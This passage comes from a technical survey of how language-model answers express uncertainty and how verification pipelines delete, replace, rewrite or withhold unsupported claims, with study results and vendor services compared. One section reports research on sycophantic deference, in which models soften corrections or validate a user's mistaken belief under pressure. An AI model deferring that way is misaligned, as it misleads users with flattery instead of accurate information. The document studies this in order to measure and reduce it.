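Eikema and colleagues instead train the model on examples of its own answers with suitable hedges added. They build each example in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into statements.
3. Estimate the confidence behind each statement from other samples.
4. Look up a hedge for that confidence and add it to the statement.
5. Join the hedged statements into a new answer.

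The hedges come from research on how people interpret probability words.

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | Certain |

In one version, a second model rewrites the sentence to include the hedge. In another, which takes less compute, a template adds a short sentence such as "It is likely" at the end. A correction step could run the same procedure on a live draft, but the repeated sampling and extra model calls would slow it down. The trained model writes the hedges itself in a single pass.

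The training data came from 5,654 PopQA questions with ten samples each. Eikema and colleagues compared trained versions of three open models with the originals, with and without an instruction to express uncertainty. Before training, the largest model, OLMo2 13B, scored 0.52 on PopQA without the instruction and 0.58 with it. Training raised its score to 0.78 with woven-in hedges and 0.73 with the template. On two other question sets, the woven-in version scored 0.76 and 0.77.

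Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. All the test questions called for short factual answers, and over 98% of the sampled answers contained only one statement. Eikema and colleagues therefore skipped the splitting step when they built the training data, so we can learn little from their results about an answer like the tax draft, which mixes firm and doubtful claims.

### Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration

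A fixed table doesn't account for differences in how readers understand "likely". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) store each hedge with a distribution of the confidence that readers might perceive. They use the Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means closer agreement among readers. Beta(14, 6) and Beta(1.4, 0.6) both have a mean of 0.70, but readers disagree widely in the second case.

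To build this lexicon, Yeh and colleagues collected hedges from three language models. Another model inserted each hedge into statements that nobody could verify, so that knowledge of the facts wouldn't affect the ratings. Three small models then acted as readers, and each rated every sentence three times. The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to the scores for each hedge.

When a draft arrives, the system estimates the confidence in it, also as a Beta distribution. It can base the estimate on the draft's wording, the probabilities the model gave to the draft's words, or resampling. If the system resamples 20 answers and 14 share the most common meaning, the estimate is Beta(14, 6).

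The system next adjusts the mean to match accuracy on labelled answers. If μ is the original mean, the new one is

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b),

where logit(μ) is the logarithm of μ/(1 − μ), σ reverses that transformation, and w and b come from the labelled data. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.6, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.71. The sum α + β stays the same, so Beta(19, 1) becomes roughly Beta(14.1, 5.9).

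Finally, the system finds the 30 hedges with the closest means and keeps the five whose whole distributions match best. A rewriter receives the draft and these five hedges and produces the new wording. Of the four methods, this one is the closest to a correction step for calibrated wording because it works on finished text and adjusts to accuracy.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on drafts from five open models, using questions from MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. They fitted w and b on the first 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. When they estimated confidence by resampling, calibration error fell by 50%, 59% and 45% on the three datasets. The method did better than both an instruction to hedge and a version that gave the rewriter the target distribution without the lexicon. It also reduced calibration error when they fitted w and b on one dataset and tested on another.

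A second reported measure, Faithfulness Divergence, is how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. The name is misleading here, because the measure is closer to calibration than to faithfulness in the sense above.

The three small models that rated the hedges also scored the rewritten answers, so they could miss the same error twice, like a model that serves as both verifier and judge. Yeh and colleagues checked these models against Tao and colleagues' human ratings, but a test with new human readers would be more convincing.

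### Training with metacognitive feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) splits expressing uncertainty into two stages. In the first, the model learns to put a faithful confidence score after each sentence. In the second, another model turns the scores into words.

The first stage uses reinforcement learning, which has the model write several answers to a question and strengthens those that earn above-average rewards. An answer earns more if its scores match the resampled confidence, and also if it is correct, calibrated and in the right format. The model must also predict what share of its scores are faithful. If the prediction is P and the true share is T, the quality of this self-assessment is

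Z = 1 − (P − T)².

If four of five scores are faithful, T is 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 then gives Z = 0.99, while a prediction of 0.2 gives Z = 0.64. When the answer's faithfulness reward is above average, training multiplies the excess by 1 + Z, so it strengthens the answer more with the accurate prediction (1.99) than with the inaccurate one (1.64).

In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the answer, a choice of hedges for each score, and details such as the intended audience. An operator can adapt the style to doctors or patients without retraining.

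Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained four small open models on 2,000 PopQA examples. Half came from the cases where, by the model's own assessment, it had expressed its confidence best, and half from those where it had done worst. The table gives average faithfulness and accuracy over ten datasets for the two largest models. It uses cMFG*, a revised measure that depends less on how a model's confidence values are spread, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

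| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness / accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 / 0.31 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.51 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.38 |
| Reinforcement learning without metacognitive feedback, scores only | 0.77 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, scores only | 0.84 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.57 |
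| The same, with scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.57 |

The two-stage method clearly performs best, and turning the scores into words reduces performance only slightly. People also preferred its hedges to those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons on naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit to the context. But its training also rewards correct answers, so it changes the model's answers as well as their wording. For Llama, resampled confidence also predicted accuracy less well when reinforcement learning included metacognitive feedback. The Brier score, an average squared error for which lower is better, was 0.26 with the feedback and 0.20 without it.

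Someone using a closed model cannot use the first stage or Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They could still combine confidence estimates from resampling with the second-stage rewriter, though Liu, Caciularu and colleagues did not test that combination.

### How rewording fails

**Readers interpret the same hedge differently.** For *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues compiled human probability values for 115 hedges from earlier research. Models often used "possible" when they were much more confident than a human reader would assume. The researchers then estimated a separate value for each hedge from how often a model was right when using it. A correction step could use these model values to interpret a draft, but it should use the human values to choose the new wording. It also has to remove the old hedge, since people tend to average several hedges in one statement.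 If "possible" conveys 0.50 and "very likely" 0.85, a sentence with both conveys about 0.68. In a test, disagreement among readers appears as a wide spread of ratings around a reasonable average. Belem and colleagues measured agreement of only about 0.25 between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

**The rewriter hedges everything.** A rewriter can reduce the average gap between confidence and decisiveness by hedging every statement moderately. To detect this, a test should report the rank correlation between the two, because a constant hedge produces no correlation. It should also count the correct, well-supported statements that became less firm. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning doesn't use one hedge for everything, but when its hedges were woven into the text, its largest losses compared with the original model came on questions where the model was confident and the new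 wording was too weak.

A model may soften a correction because the user seems attached to a mistaken belief. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) describes two forms. In excessive hedging, the model presents a clear factual answer as "nuanced". In validation before correction, it opens with enough praise or agreement that a user looking for confirmation would feel vindicated, then corrects the error. For example, when a user insisted on a false belief about possession, Claude Sonnet 4 first acknowledged how important the belief was to the user and only later mentioned the lack of scientific evidence.

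Shah ran 437 TruthfulQA scenarios in which a user asserted a misconception and pressed the point over three turns. A judge found deference in 9.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's final answers and 46.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Deference included outright agreement and false balance as well as hedging, so the rate for hedging alone is lower. Shah's system, which estimates the pressure from the user and rewrites deferential drafts, cut the rates to 1.4% and 14.2%. A fixed instruction to be truthful cut them to 2.1% and 8.5%, a better result than the system's on Gemini. Shah worked alone and relied on model judges, and both models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

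Asking the same question neutrally and then with the user's mistaken belief attached can expose deference. If the answer's wording becomes weaker but the evidence is the same, the user's opinion probably caused the hedge. The confidence estimate should come from the neutral version, because pressure from the user might also change the resampled answers and make the deferential hedge look faithful.

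**The rewriter changes the claim.** Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64.0% of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded. When the models rewrote the findings as news, the highest rate was 75.3%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Instructions to preserve certainty helped but didn't solve the problem. A rewriter asked to fix a date could therefore turn a nearby inference into a fact, a fault already common in RAGTruth. The test would reveal this if it applied Belem and colleagues' before-and-after comparison to every sentence, including those the rewriter had no reason to change.

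Changes to the facts need a separate check. Yeh and colleagues used an entailment model to score each rewrite as the probability of entailment plus half the probability of a neutral relation. A rewrite that replaced a claim with an unrelated one could still score about 0.5. Comparing names, numbers and dates before and after the edit would catch many of these substitutions.

Even that comparison misses hedges that reverse the claim. After Faithful Uncertainty Tuning with woven-in hedges, 54% of OLMo2 13B's PopQA answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sampled answer reads "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This turns a low-confidence guess into a denial, and the user still doesn't know who directed the film. Eikema and colleagues' accuracy test could not detect such reversals because it counted any answer containing the right name as correct.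 It would have accepted "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*", although he did direct it.

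## Deleting, replacing, rewriting or withholding

The table shows the system's main options when a claim fails verification. The example is the tax draft's false statement that an extension also gives the taxpayer until October 15 to pay.

| Action | What the taxpayer reads |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing about payment. The answer goes straight from the filing date to state taxes. |
| Replace with source text | The IRS's own sentence, which says that an extension covers filing but not payment. |
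| Rewrite | "For most taxpayers, any tax owed is still due on April 15." |
| Add a warning | The false sentence, followed by "We could not confirm this in IRS guidance." |
| Withhold | "We can't answer this question. Please check the IRS website." |

### What each action keeps and risks

Deleting a claim requires no new text, so a model has no new chance to invent something. Deletion suits a claim that the reader can do without, especially if the evidence doesn't address it and so provides no replacement. But it also removes whatever was right in the claim, and it leaves a gap that readers may fill with a guess. For example, if a sentence wrongly says that tax payment is due in October, deleting it may not correct the error, because a taxpayer who reads only about the October filing date could easily assume that the same date applies to payment. Deleting a condition such as "if you request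 it by April 15" can also make a true statement false.

Replacement copies its wording from the evidence. It suits facts whose exact wording matters, such as a deadline, a dose or a contract term, provided the source states them in one short passage. The passage may read awkwardly in the answer, and if the system picks the wrong passage, the answer will contain a true sentence about something else.

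Rewriting keeps more of the answer and usually reads better. It suits a partly correct claim when the evidence clearly supplies the rest. A rewrite can introduce a new factual error or express the wrong level of certainty, so it needs a second check.

A warning leaves the advice unchanged, including any errors, and the reader has to decide whether to believe it. That is reasonable for the sentence about state taxes, because the evidence neither supported nor contradicted it and it may well be true. A warning makes little sense for the payment date, because the system already has evidence that the sentence is wrong.

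Withholding an answer keeps all of its sentences, true and false, from the user. It fits questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm and the user can get a reliable answer elsewhere, for example from a pharmacist. False alarms do more harm with withholding than with deleting, replacing or rewriting, and users may react badly to a refusal.

### RARR and minimal editing

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) introduced the aim of changing as little as possible and the practice of scoring support and preservation together. The system writes questions about each part of a draft, searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage. A model then works out how the draft and the passage each answer the question. If the answers disagree, an edit model identifies the words that have to change and then changes them. The system rejects any edit that alters more than 50 characters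 or more than half the length of the text.

In one example, a draft named the chair of an Indian pay commission and said that the commission began in 2014 and reported in 2016. The source dated the report to 2015, and RARR changed only the year of the report. EFEC, an older editor, cut the passage to one sentence saying that the commission began in 2014. The source fully supported that sentence, but the edit had removed the chair and the report.

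A score for support alone would rate both edits as perfect. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could always get full marks by throwing away the draft and pasting in any document it had retrieved, since a document supports itself. They therefore measured two things. Support, S, is the share of sentences in the edited text that the evidence fully backs. Preservation, P, is

P = I × max(1 − E/L, 0),

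where L is the length of the draft in characters and E is the number of single-character changes between the draft and the edited text. I is 1 if annotators find the draft's original intent completely intact, and 0 if they don't. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

2 × S × P / (S + P),

which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An editor that wrecks the text can't make up for it with good support.

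On 150 answers to factual questions, EFEC ranked above RARR for support but below it on the combined score. EFEC raised support from 35.4% to 48.3%, but its preservation score was 10.4%, which gave it a combined score of 17.1. RARR raised support only to 43.4% but preserved 83.1%, for a combined score of 57.0. The comparison is a little unfair to EFEC, because its developers trained it on single sentences. Both methods had plenty of room for improvement. When the researchers edited 30 answers by hand until the evidence supported every sentence, they preserved 88%, for a combined score of 93.6.

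RARR's mistakes show where minimal editing goes wrong. One draft correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC, but RARR found a page advertising reruns on MeTV and changed the channel to MeTV. Another draft argued that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. The same thing would happen in the tax answer if the system corrected the payment date but kept a later sentence advising the taxpayer to find the money by autumn.

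RARR also tended to keep claims it found no support for. Some of these claims needed no support, but others were made up. Gao and colleagues recommend telling readers which parts of an edited text remain unsupported, which combines a rewrite with a warning.

### Three repairs on the same answers

At Leiden University, Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deletion, replacement and rewriting directly. They took the 916 answers that their detector had flagged, which contained 7,926 claims, and produced an untouched control and three repaired versions of each answer. Of these claims, 3,014 failed verification. The researchers applied all three repairs to those same claims, so any difference between the repaired versions came from the type of repair. They also set the threshold, the prompts and the main comparisons before computing any results.

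The repairs are nested, meaning that each one adds an option to the one before:

1. Deletion drops every failed claim.
2. Replacement first tries the source fragment that overlaps most with the claim, and drops the claim if the fragment is rejected.
3. Rewriting first asks a small language model for a new version. If that fails, it tries the source fragment, and then deletion.

A candidate fails if the gate finds a new number, date or name in it, or if the edited text does not pass a second verification.

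One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both. Replacement inserted the source's own words, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." The splitter was partly at fault because it left two facts in one claim. If it had separated them, deletion could also have kept the prison term.

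Replacement did much worse on a restaurant description. The draft called the ambiance classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements, and the verifier found almost no support for the claim. The system replaced it with a source sentence, a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The rewriter shortened the claim to "The ambiance is classy and casual."

The table gives the overall results. The last row uses the study's main judge, and the replacement figure for text is a weighted average of the figures for clean and faulty answers.

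| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed claims replaced with source text | 0 | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Failed claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Failed claims dropped | 0 | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Claims retained | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text retained | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Answers still judged faulty | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |

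Deletion reduced judged faults the most but kept the least text, and rewriting did the reverse. All three judges ranked the repairs in this order, though they disagreed widely about the size of the effects. The repairs' names are slightly misleading, because even rewriting dropped more than half of the failed claims. Only 913 of the rewriter's 1,686 proposed versions passed the gate, so a more capable rewriter or a less strict gate might give quite different results.

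The effect of deletion also varied by task. It lowered the share of answers judged faulty by about 48 percentage points for both summaries and answers to questions, but by only 34 points for descriptions of businesses, which made up 63% of the sample. At the same threshold, the verifier rejected 49.6% of claims in answers to questions and 34.3% of those in summaries. An operator whose system gives several kinds of answer probably needs a separate threshold for each, but the study did not test this.

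### What happens to sound claims

The verifier's precision was 0.401 at a recall of 0.858. It rejected 2,584 claims that the researchers could compare with the human annotations. Of these, 1,035 overlapped a passage that the annotators had marked as faulty, and 1,549 did not. Deletion therefore removed about three claims without a marked fault for every two with one.

This explains why the system changed so many good answers. The repairs edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the detector had wrongly flagged. Deletion removed an average of 2.69 claims from each edited answer and kept 74.6% of the text in the clean group, while rewriting removed 1.28 claims and kept 90.0%. When the verifier is wrong, a rewrite probably does less damage than a deletion, because a reworded true claim can still be true.

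Some of those edits may have been right, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many faults. Mulakkayala and colleagues say that their data can't show whether the edits removed overlooked faults or damaged correct answers. But a system doesn't have to edit so much. RARR left unchanged 90% of the answers that the evidence already supported almost completely. The two figures come from different data, but the designs matter too, because RARR edits only when it finds a disagreement, whereas the Leiden system acts on any claim whose support score is too low.

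### Why fewer faults can mean a worse answer

An empty answer has no faults, so a system scored only on its fault count can improve its score by deleting claims, even at random. Suppose an answer has nine claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being faulty. The chance that it contains at least one fault is 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). If the system deletes three claims at random, the chance falls to 47% (1 − 0.9⁶).

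In the Leiden study, deletion removed 38% of all claims, so some of its lead over rewriting may come from shorter answers rather than better correction. The study had no control that deleted the same number of claims at random, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Measuring retention as well helps only a little. The complaint about the menu counts as retained text, although it replaced a claim about something else. A retention figure of 80.1% also doesn't show whether the missing fifth was padding or a date the reader needed. No human readers compared the four versions, so Mulakkayala and colleagues present the repairs as different balances between support and preservation rather than as a ranking. They propose that several annotators rate all four versions, without knowing which is which, for support, completeness, helpfulness, fluency and overall preference.

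A small human evaluation by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggests what such a study might find. People checked 30 answers rewritten by FACTCORRECTOR. The original answers averaged 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims each. The system corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones, so it fixed roughly 1.6 mistakes per answer and lost or altered 1.2 correct claims. Counting faults would capture the mistakes fixed but not the correct claims that went missing.

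Correction becomes less worthwhile as drafts improve, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct claims to lose. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested four rivals to FACTCORRECTOR, with four models each, on history questions where the original answers were typically over 89% accurate. The rivals lowered the average precision of the answers in 12 of the 16 cases, while FACTCORRECTOR kept it level or improved it slightly.

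### What companies sell

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell services that check answers against documents, but they do different things with a flag.

Microsoft's correction feature rewrites sentences that the source doesn't support. The company introduced it in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), after customers asked what they could do with flagged text besides block it. According to the post, filtering out flagged passages can leave incoherent text. A language model instead rewrites an unsupported sentence to match the source if the sentence has some connection to it; otherwise, the system may delete the whole sentence. Two years later, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documentation still labels correction a preview, and the service is optimised only for English.

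One example in the documentation shows how a rewrite can fix one fault and create another. A user asks for the current interest rate, and the draft gives 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the expected correction is "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number now matches the source, but the correction omits the date, so a possibly outdated rate looks current.

Microsoft also offers a filter attached to the model itself. According to Microsoft's *Content filter annotations*, one setting blocks the answer, and another returns the position of the unsupported passage, which an application could use to place a warning.

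Amazon's main check blocks whole responses. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that the service gives each response one score for support and another for relevance to the question. If either score falls below the operator's threshold, the user instead sees a message that the operator wrote in advance. The operator can also choose to receive the scores without blocking anything. The service can't repair a single sentence, so an answer with one bad claim is either shown in full or blocked.

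The default version of this check lowers the score even for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. A newer version tolerates both, and for conversational uses AWS suggests starting it with a threshold of 0.7. Blocking also requires the application to hold the text back until the check finishes. If it streams the answer word by word, an irrelevant response can reach the user before the service marks it.

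Another Amazon service, Automated Reasoning checks, translates an answer into logical statements and tests them against the operator's rules. It only reports the results, but AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends an action for each one. If an answer breaks a rule, the application should have a model rewrite the answer and check it again. After two to five failed attempts, it should show either the best version with a warning or a default message.

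If an answer is true only under certain conditions, the application can add the conditions or ask the user about them. For example, a draft might give an October filing deadline without mentioning that the taxpayer must request an extension. The application could then ask whether the user has requested one. A question works better than any edit when the correct answer depends on something only the user knows.

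Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that gives the whole answer a support score from 0 to 1, provides citations for the claims that the source supports, and leaves the application to decide what to do with the answer. A partly supported claim counts as unsupported. The Japanese version of the page, Google Cloud's *RAG でグラウンディングを確認する*, adds that the service treats each sentence as one claim, so a sentence that names Google's founders correctly but gives the wrong founding year counts as unsupported. An application that deleted the sentence would lose the founders' names, much as deletion in the Leiden study lost the prison term. The check is fast, however, with a design target of under 500 milliseconds.

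The companies publish little evidence that these features work. Microsoft's documentation for correction and Amazon's for the grounding check give no accuracy figures. When Microsoft launched correction, it cautioned that the feature aligns text with the source documents but doesn't guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

Amazon makes much stronger claims for Automated Reasoning checks, promising "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the operator's rules (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). The guarantee, like a "valid" result, covers only the statements that the service managed to translate into logic. A news site's 2025 summary of the announcement also reports "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct AI responses". That figure is a best case, and it doesn't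 measure how many incorrect responses would pass.

### Choosing an action

The choice depends on how much harm a wrong claim could do, how good the evidence is, and whether the reader can manage without the claim. High stakes alone don't determine the choice. AWS suggests on its news blog that a financial service may need a high blocking threshold because it has little tolerance for inaccuracy, but a customer who can't find out when a payment is due may also lose money.

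The table applies to claims that lack support. If a claim is sound but worded too strongly, the system should only reword it. The recommendations are an untested judgement based on the evidence above, and they assume that the verifier is usually right. If more than half of its flags are false alarms, as in the Leiden study, an operator should first improve the verifier or send its flags for a second check, particularly before deleting or withholding anything.

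| Harm if the claim is wrong | Evidence | Can the reader do without the claim? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A reliable, current source gives the right answer | No | Replace with source text, or rewrite and verify again. Withhold if both fail. |
| High | A reliable, current source gives the right answer | Yes | Delete, unless the gap would mislead. |
| High | Silent, outdated or contradictory | No | Ask the user if she has the missing fact. Otherwise withhold and refer her to a reliable source. |
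| High | Silent, outdated or contradictory | Yes | Delete, and say that the answer doesn't cover the point. |
| Low | A reliable, current source gives the right answer | No | Rewrite and verify again. |
| Low | A reliable, current source gives the right answer | Yes | Rewrite if it is quick and cheap. Otherwise delete. |
| Low | Silent, outdated or contradictory | No | Keep, with a warning beside the claim. |
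| Low | Silent, outdated or contradictory | Yes | Delete. |

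## Repeated correction and the errors it adds

A rewritten claim needs a second check, and if it fails, the system can rewrite it again. In the cardiology pipeline, the rewriter receives each refuted claim, the verifier's reason for refuting it, and instructions to fix those problems and keep everything else. The splitter then divides the new answer into claims, and the verifier checks them again. The loop stops when the verifier refutes nothing, which Masimov and colleagues call convergence. It also stops after three rounds, so that a claim the verifier never accepts doesn't keep the user waiting forever.

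Another round of correction can help, as it did with the word "always" in the tax answer, but it also risks making a correct sentence wrong.

### When a model checks its own work

Early systems used the same model to draft, check and revise an answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, Chain-of-Verification, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

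Models often get a fact wrong in a longer answer but right when asked about it separately, and the method relies on this. When Llama 65B, a model from 2023, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a model repeated its own mistakes when it could see its draft while answering the checking questions, so they also put each question in a separate prompt without the draft. On biographies, the share of supported facts was 55.9% for ordinary drafts, 60.8% when the model could see the draft during checking and 63.7% when it couldn't. An extra step that compared each answer with the draft raised the share to 71.4%.

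The average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the share of facts that were correct gives about 9.3 correct facts before correction and 8.8 after, while wrong facts fell from 7.3 to 3.5. The correction was worthwhile here because it removed many more wrong facts than correct ones. On the lists of names, the best version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but correct names also fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of more than a third.

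Hiding the draft prevents copying, but it can't fix errors the model has learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that Chain-of-Verification may confirm incorrect answers without external data. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) raised a similar objection about reasoning and recommended using valid outside feedback when it is available.

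In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When the models were told, based on an answer key, that an answer was wrong, finding the first faulty step and restarting from there produced gains of 20–40%. When they had to judge their own answers, the same method turned 10.9% of the originally right answers into wrong ones and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong answers. The models could often repair an error once they knew about it, but they were poor at judging whether an answer contained one.

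Asking for nine verdicts and acting only if all nine were "incorrect" reduced the damage to 6.0%, but also reduced the repairs to 3.5%. The way the loop ended was much more informative.

| How the loop ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected its answer but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop reached its limit | 77.4% | 5.4% |

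Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the original answer in the last two cases, which turned a net loss into a net gain. With this safeguard, their method beat Chain-of-Verification on every model except the smallest.

Stronger models don't necessarily correct themselves better. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 reached a correction rate of 68% over three rounds, while DeepSeek stayed at 20% after the first round. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, but DeepSeek more often set up the problem wrongly, and rereading rarely fixes that kind of error.

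In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models judged whether recommendations based on a flawed simulator still held, then reviewed their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so its review reduced its errors by only two.

### The cardiology study

A verifier that can consult documents doesn't depend on the model's memory, but it can still misjudge a claim. Masimov and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines, and a practising internist reviewed every question. One hundred of the questions describe patients based on 89 published cases, and the other 60 ask for facts such as a treatment threshold.

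The pipeline has five stages: drafting, splitting, retrieval, verification and correction. GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts and rewrites, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split the answers and verified the claims. The drafting model wasn't given the guidelines and was told not to hedge, so that errors would occur naturally and be easy to check. A service that retrieves documents before drafting would probably make fewer errors.

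The researchers compared four ways of retrieving evidence and ran each three times on every question, for a total of 1,920 runs. For each repetition of a question, all four set-ups checked the same draft, so any difference in the first round of flags came from retrieval or from chance variation in the verifier.

They then audited all 606 claims that the verifier had refuted on first reading. Of these, 284 were genuine errors, and 235 agreed with the guidelines and had been wrongly refuted. The other 87 matched an outside source or a different version of a guideline.

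| Evidence searched | Claims refuted | Genuine errors | Precision | Loops that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 86.0% |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 89.5% |
| Small passages from the relevant guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 85.2% |
| Small passages from the relevant section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 95.1% |

The last set-up did best, but it received the guideline section each question came from. A live system would usually have to predict the section, unless the doctor was already reading it. Even with the section provided, about half of the refutations were wrong.

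This is partly because the errors were small. The 606 refutations came from 160 distinct claims, 59 of which were actually wrong. Of those 59, 25 gave a wrong numerical threshold, and only six attributed content to a part of the guideline that didn't contain it. The verifier had to use five short passages to spot a slightly changed number or a recommendation applied to the wrong group of patients.

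### How a wrong refutation becomes a wrong answer

The audit also followed each distinct claim through the correction loop. The table leaves out the 26 claims that disagreed with the guidelines on file only because they relied on another source or version.

| Outcome | Genuine errors (59) | Correct claims refuted by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| The final claim was correct | 38 | 18 |
| The rewriter weakened the claim | 8 | 17 |
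| The rewriter introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| The claim stayed as it was | 1 | 12 |
| The verifier still refuted it at the cap | 6 | 8 |
| Outcomes differed between runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

The loop fixed 64% of the genuine errors. It also turned one in five of the wrongly refuted claims into an error.

Take the earlier case of the correct October filing date, which the verifier refutes because of a paragraph that gives military personnel abroad until June. The rewriter must now fix a claim that has nothing wrong with it, and it has three ways to respond:

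- It can change October to June. The verifier looks up the new claim, finds the same military paragraph and accepts it. The loop has converged on a wrong date.
- It can write "you may have extra time to file". No passage contradicts this, so the loop converges again, but the taxpayer has lost the date she asked for.
- It can keep October. The verifier refutes the date again, and the loop continues until it reaches the cap.

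Two of these three loops converge, but neither gives her the right date. Convergence means only that the verifier no longer refutes any claim in the answer. Similarly, the finding that 96.2% to 98.8% of all final answers contained no refuted claim does not show that those answers were correct, because the refutations came from the same verifier.

The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 had been correct all along, and the other 49 were the genuine errors mentioned earlier. Correction had introduced 17 of those errors, and the loop had failed to fix another 26. Three more came from other guideline versions, and the last three were new.

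These 49 errors include only those the verifier still flagged. They would not include a mistake like the June date, which it accepted. Masimov and colleagues mention 44 instances of correction harm elsewhere in their results, so some of the harm probably reached the final answers unflagged.

This also affects their headline claim that the pipeline reduces hallucinated content by "roughly an order of magnitude". They compare 284 wrong claims at the start with 32 final *answers* that contained an error. Counting claims both times, the fall is from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. Even that overstates the reduction, because a blind expert review found further errors among the claims the verifier had accepted.

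### What three runs gain and cost

The results also varied a lot between runs. A single run caught only 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 distinct errors, depending on the retrieval set-up. Combining the flags from three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%. More than half of the errors caught this way were flagged in just one run, and only about 12% in all three.

Three runs cost about five cents per question, compared with less than two cents for one. The extra false alarms are a more serious problem. Of the 160 distinct claims that the verifier refuted in at least one run, only 37% were errors, a lower share than when repeated refutations of the same claim are counted separately. False refutations recur across runs less often than correct ones, so combining runs adds many different false alarms, each of which sends a sound claim to the rewriter.

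Requiring at least three of the four retrieval set-ups to refute a claim raised precision to 50.7%, but the system missed more than a third of the errors. Claims that all four refuted were errors 56.4% of the time, compared with 26.0% for claims that only one refuted.

An operator may not get the same gain from three runs. Each run appears to have started with a new draft, so a run may have been counted as missing errors that its draft didn't contain. A live service has only one draft to correct, so it would have to verify that draft three times, which the study didn't test separately. The 59 errors also exclude any that every run missed, so the true recall of the combined runs is probably lower than 71% to 80%.

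### Converging at the expense of usefulness

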